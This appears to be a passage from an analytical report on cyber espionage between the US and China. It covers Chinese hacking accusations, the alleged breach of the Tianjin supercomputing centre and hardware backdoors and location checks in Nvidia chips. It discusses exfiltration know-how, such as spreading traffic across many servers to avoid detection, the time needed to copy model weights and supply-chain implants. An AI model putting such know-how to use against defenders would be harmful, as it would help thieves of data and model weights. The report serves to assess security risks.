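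### Accusations from 2023 to August 2025

Later accusations often came with less evidence. In July 2023 Chinese state media reported, supposedly based on a report by CVERC and 360, that the United States had hacked earthquake sensors in Wuhan. SentinelOne looked for that report in early 2024 and couldn't find it on the website of either organisation or any government agency.

In December 2024 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, announced two cases. It said intruders had attacked a large company in the "smart energy and digital information industry" since May 2023, starting with flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The other victim was a research institute for advanced materials. A longer account followed in January. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) reports that the attackers used a flaw in a document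 management system to steal an administrator's password on 19 August 2024 and logged in with it two days later. They then took over the server that distributed software updates and used it to infect more than 270 computers, according to Global Times (2025).

That account makes technical sense because staff computers are set up to trust an update server, so an intruder who controls one doesn't have to break into each machine. But criminals use this method too, so it reveals little about who the intruder was. State media described US intelligence agencies as the suspected culprits. SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms* noted that the State Department had not acknowledged the claims.

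In April 2025, police in Harbin named people they accused of attacking the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February, for the NSA. Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, which carries a Reuters report, says the police also accused the agency of attacking energy, transport, water, communications and defence research organisations in the surrounding province. CVERC counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' information systems. Such a count can include the automated probes that every large public website receives, and "from abroad" means from any country other than China. The accusations against named individuals are more specific, but the names alone don't let outsiders check how the police identified them.

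Inside View, a blog that relayed Chinese news coverage, adds that Chinese officials believed the NSA had used AI agents to find flaws and write code during an attack. The only evidence the blog offers is the officials' analysis of the code, and it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code.

In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China accused the United States of attacking two military companies. Bloomberg Government's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes the association as a little-known body backed by China's internet regulator. The association said the attackers had broken in through Microsoft Exchange and controlled a major defence company's email servers for nearly a year, starting in July 2022 according to China Daily (2025). In 2021 the United States and its allies had accused Chinese state hackers of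 exploiting Exchange, so a break-in through Exchange doesn't show which country was responsible.

### The National Time Service Center

The MSS accusation most relevant to sabotage, made on 19 October 2025, concerns the National Time Service Center, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The center generates China's standard time and distributes it to telecoms, finance, power, transport and defence users. Phone networks, payment records and power grids all rely on computers in different places agreeing on the time, so false time signals could cause faults in all of them.

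According to Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the MSS alleged that in 2022 the NSA stole information from the phones of the national time centre's staff by exploiting flaws in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand, which the MSS did not name. The MSS also alleged that in 2023 and 2024 the NSA used 42 types of tool against several of the centre's internal networks and tried to get into an important timing system. According to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*, that system is a ground-based backup to China's satellite navigation, and the MSS said the NSA wanted a position from which to disable it.

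News reports differ on how much evidence China released. The MSS post contained none. *The Record* at first reported that there was no evidence, then issued a correction because CNCERT had published a technical analysis. Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* says that the MSS released no forensic samples or indicators of compromise, the traces other defenders could look for on their own networks. Both reports can be right, because an analysis can describe an attack at length without including the files outsiders would need to test it. *The Record* found no support for the accusation from China's allies or private security companies.

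The NSA said that it "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations". The US embassy in Beijing said that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, but did not address the accusation. Neither answer is evidence for or against the accusation, because an agency that never comments on its operations would say the same whether or not it was true.

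The alleged purpose is also uncertain. Spying on a system and disabling it later may require much the same access, so access alone doesn't prove that an intruder planned sabotage. A tool that could change the time signal, or a copy of the attackers' orders, might be evidence of such a plan, but news coverage of the MSS announcement mentions neither.

### Accusations about AI companies

Chinese claims about attacks on AI have been vaguer. In late January 2025, soon after the release of R1, DeepSeek was hit by extensive cyberattacks. China Daily reported that the Chinese company 360 had traced all the attacking internet addresses to the United States. Those addresses don't identify the attacker, since anyone in the world can rent or hijack an American server. CVERC and 360 had also said in 2022 that the NSA's TAO unit hid behind servers in 17 other countries, so an attack that came openly from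 American addresses would not fit their own account of NSA methods.

A more relevant accusation appeared on 27 August 2026, when *Global Times* quoted an unnamed security expert on NightEagle, an American hacking group active since at least 2023. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) lists the group's main targets as leading Chinese organisations in semiconductors, quantum technology, AI, large language models and defence. The expert said that NightEagle began sustained attacks on organisations using large models after China's AI industry took off, and that it was especially interested in AI development in the aerospace sector. The group stole email from important accounts at one unnamed victim for nearly a year.

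According to the same expert, a second group, UTG-Q-020, broke into government contractors in 2025 and used that access towards the end of the year to reach large numbers of computers in government offices. The article doesn't name the contractors or the government bodies, and it includes no technical evidence for either group.

Even if true, the NightEagle claim mostly concerns email, not training systems. None of the accusations against the NSA described so far includes the theft of a model's weights or a lasting presence in a training cluster.

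### Why China publishes these accusations

Many Western specialists think China makes these claims to deflect attention from its own hacking. SentinelOne traces the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned China over the Exchange attacks. *Global Times* mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, and 24 times in 2022 in connection with hacking tools or operations. SentinelOne found that Chinese reports up to 2023 largely reused leaked American documents, and that Chinese firms never published the underlying technical data that foreign firms normally provide.

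Weber (2025), in *China’s attribution strategy has changed; it’s time for us to catch up*, finds a pattern in when China responds. If Japan, Taiwan or Germany accuses China alone, Beijing ignores or denies the charge. When they do so together with the United States, it makes accusations of its own. The timing of several Chinese claims fits:

| Western accusation or action | Chinese response or claim | Source |
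|---|---|---|
| July 2021: joint statement on the Exchange attacks | From early 2022: English-language campaign about US hacking | SentinelOne |
| 2023: Microsoft and Five Eyes agencies accuse Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, of pre-positioning in US infrastructure | From April 2024: CVERC reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention | Weber |
| Late 2024: US officials blame China for hacking telecoms companies | December 2024: the materials institute and the energy technology company | CyberScoop |
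| August 2025: more than a dozen allied countries accuse three Chinese companies | October 2025: the National Time Service Center | The Record |
| 26 August 2026: the US government seizes domains it links to Chinese state hackers | 27 August 2026: NightEagle and UTG-Q-020 | Feng |

The table makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The United States accuses China of hacking so often that almost any Chinese claim will come soon after an American one. Timing can help explain why China published a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A government that discovers a real intrusion may well keep it secret until disclosing it is useful. The MSS says the attack on the time centre took place between 2022 and 2024, but it announced the case in October 2025. It may have been waiting for a useful moment, or the investigation may have taken a long time.

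The Volt Typhoon reports damage CVERC's credibility more. Weber says that one report misrepresented the findings of two American security companies to argue that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang with no government links. If CVERC distorted published sources that anyone can check, its descriptions of logs that nobody else has seen deserve less trust.

China's critics have interests too. SentinelOne is an American company, and Weber's article advises Western governments on how to counter Chinese claims. Antiy, one of the Chinese firms that SentinelOne criticised, published a rebuttal titled *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*. SentinelOne thinks Chinese firms probably withhold their data because of state secrecy laws, which would apply to true accusations as much as to false ones. It also warns against ignoring the claims. By early 2024 the MSS had published four accounts of catching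 foreign spies, three of whom allegedly worked for the United States, and American officials privately confirmed one of those three cases to reporters. That case involved human spying, so it doesn't confirm any of the hacking claims, but it shows that the MSS sometimes tells the truth about American espionage.

Infosecurity Magazine's *China Targets US Hacking Ops in Media Offensive* quotes Dakota Cary from the SentinelOne report. The report doesn't contradict his 2026 remark about the Tianjin files, since a person can believe both that foreign governments have probably penetrated Chinese systems and that China's published evidence of it is poor.

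### How the CIA lost its agents in China

Intelligence services can also lose their access, sometimes before they understand why. The *New York Times* reported in 2017, citing current and former US officials, that China had dismantled the CIA's network of agents in the country between late 2010 and the end of 2012, killing at least a dozen sources and imprisoning others. The CIA had spent years building the network, and some of its sources worked inside the Chinese government.

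American investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its agents. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that this system had serious flaws and had probably played an important part in the disaster. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence information to China, but US prosecutors never proved in court that he had betrayed the network. Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials, and the CIA has not published its own account.

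Like these people, an implant usually has to communicate with its operators, which gives it a similar weakness. If a service uses the same communication method for many implants, a defender who discovers one may be able to find the rest. Chinese investigators who discover an implant could also leave it in place and feed it false information. The NSA might then believe it still had good access to a laboratory when the MSS controlled what it saw.

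American intelligence's human sources in China were being caught in the same years that the NSA had some of its successes. Shotgiant had given the NSA access to Huawei's email by 2010, and the report on tapping Chinese signals intelligence dates from 2011. One agency's success against one target was therefore a poor guide to American access to China as a whole.

### From past intrusions to current access

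The leaked documents establish that the NSA wanted access to Chinese networks and had the skill to get it. It read Huawei's email, took the company's source code and tapped a Chinese intelligence operation. It very probably also hacked Tsinghua and Chinese telecoms companies, although the evidence is less direct. The leaks are stronger evidence that the NSA intended to hack government ministries than that it succeeded. China's accusations, if true, would show that it did succeed and would extend the record to 2025. It would be surprising if all of them were false, given what the NSA was doing before 2013.

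This evidence does not establish whether a foreign service has access to Chinese AI systems now. Snowden's documents became public before DeepSeek existed. The leaks gave Huawei and Chinese telecoms companies good reason to look for intruders and replace equipment, so the access described in the documents is probably gone. The MSS says it cut off the attack on the National Time Service Center and strengthened the centre's defences.

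The record is also biased towards access that has ended. An intrusion usually becomes public because someone leaks it or because the victim finds it, and either event gives the victim a chance to remove the intruder.

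## The alleged breach of the Tianjin supercomputing centre

The alleged breach in Tianjin became public when someone tried to sell the data. According to the *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) from SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen data, a user called airborneshark1 advertised the files on a criminal forum on 4 February 2026. The files supposedly came from China's National Supercomputing Center and totalled more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram. SpyCloud thinks one person probably ran both accounts and that the screenshots point to the Tianjin centre. The seller claimed to have material from two state aircraft makers and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), among others.

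Reports of the price differ. SpyCloud says the seller wanted 10 units of Monero, a cryptocurrency, for the whole collection, which it converts to about $320. 自由時報's *駭客宣稱攻陷中國國家超級計算中心 出售「10PB」海量機密* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says that 10 Monero, or about NT$120,000, bought only a list of the files, and that the highest bidder would get the data. NT$120,000 is nearly US$4,000, so SpyCloud's $320 looks like the price of a single Monero. Yee reports thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for everything. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an article on an aerospace website, treats the varying prices as a reason for scepticism, but a conversion error by SpyCloud would explain most of the conflict.

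### What the samples contained

Marc Hofer reviewed a few gigabytes of samples for his blog, NetAskari (*China's massive data leak of military secrets*). He found reports, handbooks, radar data and simulations of weapons hitting targets, many of them from 2024 and 2025. One document, marked secret for ten years, was a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition. Its simulated targets included an aircraft carrier, several bunkers and a HIMARS rocket launcher, an American system that Taiwan has recently bought. The samples also included screenshots of internal directories and some user credentials.

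SpyCloud found a user manual for a system called HPC1, an "AeroStealth" folder of aerodynamic modelling, and another folder on the design of stealthy flying-wing aircraft. The flying-wing folder contained a pirated copy of FEKO, a program for modelling how radar waves behave. SpyCloud wondered whether the pirated copy had let the intruder in, but found no obvious malware in it.

Hofer judged the samples genuine. Dakota Cary told Yee that they were "exactly what I would expect to see" from the centre, and that their variety matched the range of its customers. A forger would also have aimed for that, but inventing gigabytes of consistent technical data is a lot of work for a sale that may never happen. More likely, the files are real and the seller exaggerated their source or number. Someone who had hacked one defence customer, for example, might have its weapons simulations and its copy of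 the HPC1 manual. The directory screenshots and credentials are better evidence of access to the centre itself, provided they cover more than one customer's account.

None of this evidence establishes the size of the collection. The samples make up less than a millionth of the claimed total. The seller could have offered stronger proof by letting a researcher choose files at random from the full list. Yee reports that CNN could not verify the origin of the data, FlamingChina's claims or the seller's account of the intrusion.

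### How the seller claims to have got in

Hofer later contacted someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker, and published a summary of the conversation on 25 March (NetAskari, in *NSCC hack*). The person said they got in through a compromised "VPN domain controller". CNN shortened this to "VPN domain", which omits an important detail. A domain controller is the server that checks passwords and sets permissions for a network of Windows machines, so an intruder who controls one can usually log in as almost anyone.

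Other evidence fits this account without proving it. SpyCloud thought the intruder had used a remote desktop session, which shows another computer's screen over a network, to open files and take screenshots. Unnamed experts quoted by 自由時報 noticed Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting for most users in 2020. Supercomputers almost always run Linux, so the Windows machines were probably office computers or ones that people used to log in to the supercomputers. The experts also said that the centre had no internal barriers, so a break-in at one point gave access to everything, but it is hard to see how they could tell that from screenshots.

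The person told Hofer that a botnet, a network of machines under the hacker's control, had then copied the data piece by piece over about six months. If the copying was finished when the sale began, the intruder must have had access by early August 2025. The same botnet supposedly stored the data and could replace damaged files because it still had access to the centre. If so, the centre had still not shut the intruder out seven weeks after the first advertisement. But a seller has a reason to claim continuing access, because it makes the product more valuable.

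Hofer saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed about the claimed amount of data. He did not treat it as proof and received no new samples. Overall, he thought the operation was closer to "real" than "fake".

### Could 10 petabytes leave unnoticed?

Copying 10 petabytes in six months requires an average of about 630 megabytes a second, or 5 gigabits a second, day and night. That is about 55 terabytes a day. If the transfers ran for only eight hours a night, they would need about 15 gigabits a second.

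Large research sites often have internet connections of 10 or 100 gigabits a second, but the capacity of the Tianjin centre's connection isn't public. The theft would have used half the capacity of a 10-gigabit line for half a year, and someone would probably have noticed, if only because users complained. It would have used 5% of a 100-gigabit line over the same period.

According to Cary, the intruder sent small amounts of data to many different servers, which is less likely to set off an alarm than a large flow to one place. With 1,000 receiving machines, each would get only about 5 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. This would hide the transfer from a defender who watches only individual connections. But all the data still has to leave the centre, so a defender who measures total outgoing traffic and knows what is normal could notice the increase.

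The centre's normal traffic may be heavy. Fliegerfaust reports that the centre's website claims more than 20,000 computing tasks a day. Divided among that many tasks, 55 terabytes is about 2.7 gigabytes each, a modest output for a large simulation. The theft could have looked like six months of heavy use if many customers download their results, but it would have stood out if most leave them at the centre.

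Storing the data would also be difficult. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes vx-underground, a group that runs an archive of malware samples and had never heard of FlamingChina. The group estimated that commercial storage for 10 petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month at its cheapest, or $150,000 a month if the files had to be readily available. A few months of storage could cost as much as the seller hoped to earn. Storing the data on hijacked computers would avoid that cost, but at 100 gigabytes per computer it would take 100,000 of them, plus extras to allow for owners switching off their machines or removing the malware.

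A smaller theft would avoid most of these problems:

| Data copied in six months | Average rate | Equivalent in continuous high-definition video streams |
|---|---|---|
| 10 petabytes | 5 gigabits a second | 1,000 |
| 1 petabyte | 500 megabits a second | 100 |
| 100 terabytes | 50 megabits a second | 10 |
| 1 terabyte | 0.5 megabits a second | a tenth of one |

The full claimed theft is physically possible but would need a fast connection, inattentive defenders and a very large botnet. A theft of 100 terabytes would need none of these and could still include everything in the samples many times over. Hofer doubted the figure in his first review. He thought someone would eventually have noticed such a large transfer, and that an insider had probably helped. An insider could also have taken a smaller collection out on hard drives, without any internet traffic.

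At the rate the Tianjin seller claimed, a one-terabyte AI model (about a trillion weights) would take about 26 minutes to copy out. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take less than two days. A laboratory therefore can't count on noticing the theft of a model from traffic volume alone, even if the seller exaggerated a hundredfold.

### What has emerged since

As far as is publicly known, nobody has confirmed or refuted the breach since CNN's report. Fliegerfaust found no warning on the centre's notices page on 10 April, but the newest notice there dated from June 2023, so the lack of a warning is only weak evidence against a breach.

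On 16 September 2026 the MSS warned organisations about out-of-date antivirus software and gave three examples. One of them, in 华商网's *国家安全部：一科研单位遭黑客入侵 大量重要数据被窃取* (2026), resembles the alleged Tianjin breach. Hackers from abroad planted malware on a research organisation's server, then stole and resold a large amount of important data. But the MSS did not name the organisation or give a date, and it blamed no government, as it had over the time centre. The details also differ from the Tianjin claims. The hackers got in through an unpatched office administration system rather than a VPN domain controller, and they resold the data, while FlamingChina's was reportedly still unsold in March. The notice is better evidence that such thefts happen in Chinese research than that one happened in Tianjin.

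Japan handled a similar case more openly. *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the research institute Riken opened an investigation into its Fugaku supercomputer in November 2026, after someone installed unauthorised software on it. The intruder may have taken personal data on more than 4,000 users. Riken took the machine offline, and according to *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026), the institute still didn't know what had left the network. The Tianjin centre may not know either, even if it has investigated.

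### Why a supercomputing centre is different from an AI laboratory

The Tianjin centre was built with NUDT and serves customers in fields such as aerospace, weather forecasting, genetics and new materials. Most need a supercomputer only occasionally, so they share this one, logging in remotely to upload data and collect results. CNN reports more than 6,000 customers, and the centre's website claims nearly 10,000. These figures count customers, not victims, although Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* states that data "was stolen from 6,000 state-controlled entities".

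A commercial cluster for training large AI models usually serves one company or a few large tenants, and one training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Far fewer people need to log in than at a centre like Tianjin's, and nearly all of them may work for the same employer. The most valuable files are a few sets of model weights and the code that produced them. This makes it easier to restrict access and notice unusual behaviour. A company that rents part of a shared cloud loses some of that advantage.

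The hardware usually differs too. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, for which specialised AI chips are much faster. But the distinction is weakening. LineShine, a Chinese machine that became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in June 2026, uses only general-purpose processors, which have built-in units for AI calculations. 广东省高性能计算学会's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026), an announcement by a regional computing society, lists simulation, scientific computing and running AI models among the machine's uses.

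The Tianjin centre also offers AI services and supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building models, so an intruder there might find AI built for science or weapons design. The flying-wing folder refers to the X-47B, an American stealth drone. SpyCloud points out that Chinese engineers used that drone in 2025 to demonstrate a way of improving stealth simulations with reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. This is a possible link to military AI research, but none of the published descriptions of the samples mentions a language model or its weights.

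The case is therefore most relevant to computing that the state provides to many organisations at once. If the samples came from the centre, secret weapons research was stored on a system that someone could enter through its remote-access service. Leading AI laboratories have different networks and staff, and their defences could be better or worse.

### Two databases that needed no break-in

In 2022 an anonymous user of a hacker forum offered to sell records on up to a billion Chinese citizens, apparently from the Shanghai police. According to Yee, the database had been open to anyone on the internet for more than a year. BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History* puts its size at over 23 terabytes, which would take about ten hours to copy at the rate claimed for Tianjin. Foreign intelligence services could also have found the database while it was exposed,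 without having to defeat any security, and would have had no reason to announce it.

The other exposure was at DeepSeek, a leading AI laboratory. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Wiz said that an outsider could have taken full control of the database and perhaps moved further into DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed off the database soon after Wiz got in touch.

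The DeepSeek database is better evidence about AI laboratories than the Tianjin case, because it belonged to an AI laboratory and Wiz, a named security company, examined it directly. The evidence is still limited, because Wiz did not report finding model weights or reaching a training cluster, and it isn't known whether anyone else found the database first. DeepSeek may also protect its weights more carefully than its logs.

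### From criminals to intelligence services

If a criminal did breach the Tianjin centre, the NSA would have been able to as well. The breach would mean that the centre fell short of RAND's SL3, whether the thief was an outsider or had help from inside, and a leading state service is more capable than either kind of thief.

To have obtained the data, an intelligence service must have wanted it, tried to get it and been able to. It is easy to believe that a service wanted Tianjin's data and tried to get it. Fliegerfaust quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, who said in 2021 that supercomputing was vital for developing many modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and a centre that NUDT helped to build is an obvious target. Cary's remark that interested governments may already have the data is therefore reasonable, but he inferred it from motive and weak defences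 and offered no evidence of another intruder.

The inference is weaker for other sites. Criminals look for easy targets, so the places they break into are likely to be worse defended than average. In an invented example, half of all Chinese sites are weak and the rest are strong, and a state service succeeds at 90% of the weak sites it tries and 40% of the strong ones. Its chance at a site picked at random is 65%. If criminals have broken into one site, that site is probably weak, which raises the figure for it to nearly 90%. The figure for an unrelated laboratory should rise only to the extent that the break-in is evidence that weak sites are more common than people had thought.

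If the Tianjin centre responded to the sale by resetting passwords and replacing its remote-access servers, it may have cut off any foreign intelligence service's access along with the thief's. In that case, the sale is some evidence that a foreign service had access in 2025, but perhaps makes it less likely that one has access now.

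## Foreign chips and software, and China's efforts to replace them

Changing passwords would not protect the Tianjin centre, or any other, from a weakness built into its equipment. Chinese AI developers still rely heavily on chips from Nvidia, an American company subject to US law, and many Chinese organisations have used American software to defend their networks. Chinese officials fear that these products contain features the US government could use against China. Their concerns about chips involve three different features, which people often confuse in public debate.

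### Backdoors, shut-offs and location checks

A hardware backdoor is a hidden means of access in a chip's circuits or in its firmware, the low-level code that controls it. A backdoor in an AI chip could give a spy access to a model's weights, which the chip holds in memory while the model runs. But the chip connects to the outside world only through its server and the data centre's network, so the spy would still need to get the weights past their defences. A backdoor could also corrupt calculations, even on an isolated cluster.

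A remote shut-off, or kill switch, lets someone disable a chip from a distance. In one design, the chip stops when it receives an order, which isolating the cluster would block. In another, the chip stops unless it receives a new licence every few weeks, so isolating the cluster would eventually trigger the shut-off. Neither design lets anyone read data. A foreign state could use a shut-off to halt Chinese AI work in a crisis, though probably only once, because Chinese buyers would no longer trust the supplier.

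A location check shows roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly twice as far, so that chip can't be in China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be congested. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it.

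A check like this gives a foreign state a map of where chips are, which might reveal a secret military data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the checks, says the software would not show what a chip was computing, and that a chip would keep working normally if someone moved it. That is true of software designed this way, but an update could give it new powers, so it matters who controls the updates and whether the chip's owner can inspect or refuse them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory tracking could itself introduce flaws for hackers to exploit.

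The same applies to the ordinary drivers that every Nvidia chip needs, which already have extensive permissions on the server. A foreign intelligence service would find it simpler to use a malicious driver update than a backdoor in the chip itself.

Nvidia can limit its chips before it sells them. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said Nvidia made the A800, a version for China, by blowing tiny electrical fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections. This does not show that Nvidia could do the same to a chip already running in Guizhou.

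### Precedents for tampering

The NSA has tampered with equipment on its way to customers. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document from the Snowden files. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers bound for the agency's targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. An accompanying photograph showed people opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker.

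This method doesn't require the manufacturer's help or knowledge, so Nvidia could be telling the truth about its chips even if a particular server reached China with an implant inside.

Governments around the world bought encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG for decades. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, largely from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. They rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

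According to the *Post*, China and the Soviet Union were never customers because they suspected the company had ties to the West. They were right, and avoiding the company protected their own messages, but not what other governments wrote about their dealings with Beijing.

Crypto AG is a poor comparison for Nvidia, however, because it sold a specialised product to foreign governments. American companies, hospitals and government agencies use Nvidia's chips, and researchers around the world study them. A backdoor in every chip would endanger American users too, as it would in widely used open-source code, so tampering with a few chosen shipments is the more plausible threat.

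### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 21 July, the MSS warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks".

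*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also referred to American proposals for location checks. Two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". These proposals gave China good reason to worry about future chips, but they are weak evidence that the H20 could be tracked, because lawmakers would have less reason to demand a feature that Nvidia's chips already had.

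Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that hardwired controls would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that customers install and control themselves.

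Nvidia and China both had commercial motives. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that American officials had said those sales could slow Huawei's growth in China. China could therefore help Huawei by discouraging the sales.

The regulator has published no proof for its statement that Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues" (Geopolitechs' translation). The English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, says only that the risks "have been alleged" (*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told reporters what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks" (CTILS, *Experts*, 2025). Under Chinese law, a summons isn't a penalty and doesn't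 establish that the company did anything wrong.

China has plenty of H20s and capable engineers, but no Chinese laboratory has publicly shown an H20 being shut off on command, which would have settled the argument about a shut-off. The lack of a demonstration counts somewhat against a shut-off that is easy to find. It is weaker evidence against a well-hidden backdoor, which might respond only to a signal that investigators would never think to send. The MSS might also prefer to keep a discovery secret.

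### The Chip Security Act

The bill has become milder since the summons. The Senate version published by the U.S. Congress would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it accept periodic on-site audits instead of location checks, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

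Descriptions of this version of the bill conflict. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House committee on China said the bill required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, which fits the bill's text better.

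Chinese buyers have more reason to worry about the bill's second stage. The Commerce Department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any it thought appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the corresponding study in the original bill covered ways to verify what a chip was computing, slow it down or disable it. A location check doesn't need a shut-off, but that study might have led to one.

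In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland says the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. It had not yet become law, but was likely to, since Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

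The American chip industry's trade group, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

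### Nvidia's own location software

By then Nvidia already had software that could locate chips. In December 2025, it had announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could choose to install. The service sends data on each chip's activity, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud, but can't change how the chip runs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the service estimates location from network delays. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

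The service has since become less voluntary. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock.

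Nvidia's monitoring software does little to expose an Nvidia chip in Inner Mongolia, because the chip's owner can choose not to install it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part in the original version, so it was unlikely to stop smuggling.

The software matters more to a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia. It records how busy the chips are, how much power they use and how heavily they communicate with one another, but it doesn't collect model weights. Someone with those records could probably tell when a large training run began and how many chips it used. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. Even so, the records pass through an American company's cloud service, where US authorities could seek them by legal order.

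### Trackers in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Its sources, two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice, said the tracked shipments were under investigation and included servers from Dell and Super Micro. Investigators hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers.

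Nvidia has said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). This is consistent with the Reuters report, which was about investigators rather than manufacturers.

A tracker of this kind reports its position but doesn't read the server's data, and someone who finds it can remove it. But if Reuters is right, US agents have opened servers that were likely to end up in China and put trackers inside them. Installing an implant would take more skill, but the agents would already have access to the machines. There is no public evidence that any intelligence service has put an implant in an AI server bound for China.

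### How smuggling adds to the risk

Buyers of smuggled servers, unlike most legal buyers, cannot know who handled the equipment or ask the manufacturer to check anything suspicious. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises allegations about one smuggling route from a case US prosecutors brought in March 2026, which no court had yet upheld. Prosecutors alleged that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that some travelled through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China in unmarked boxes while inspectors were shown replicas. About $510 million of equipment allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

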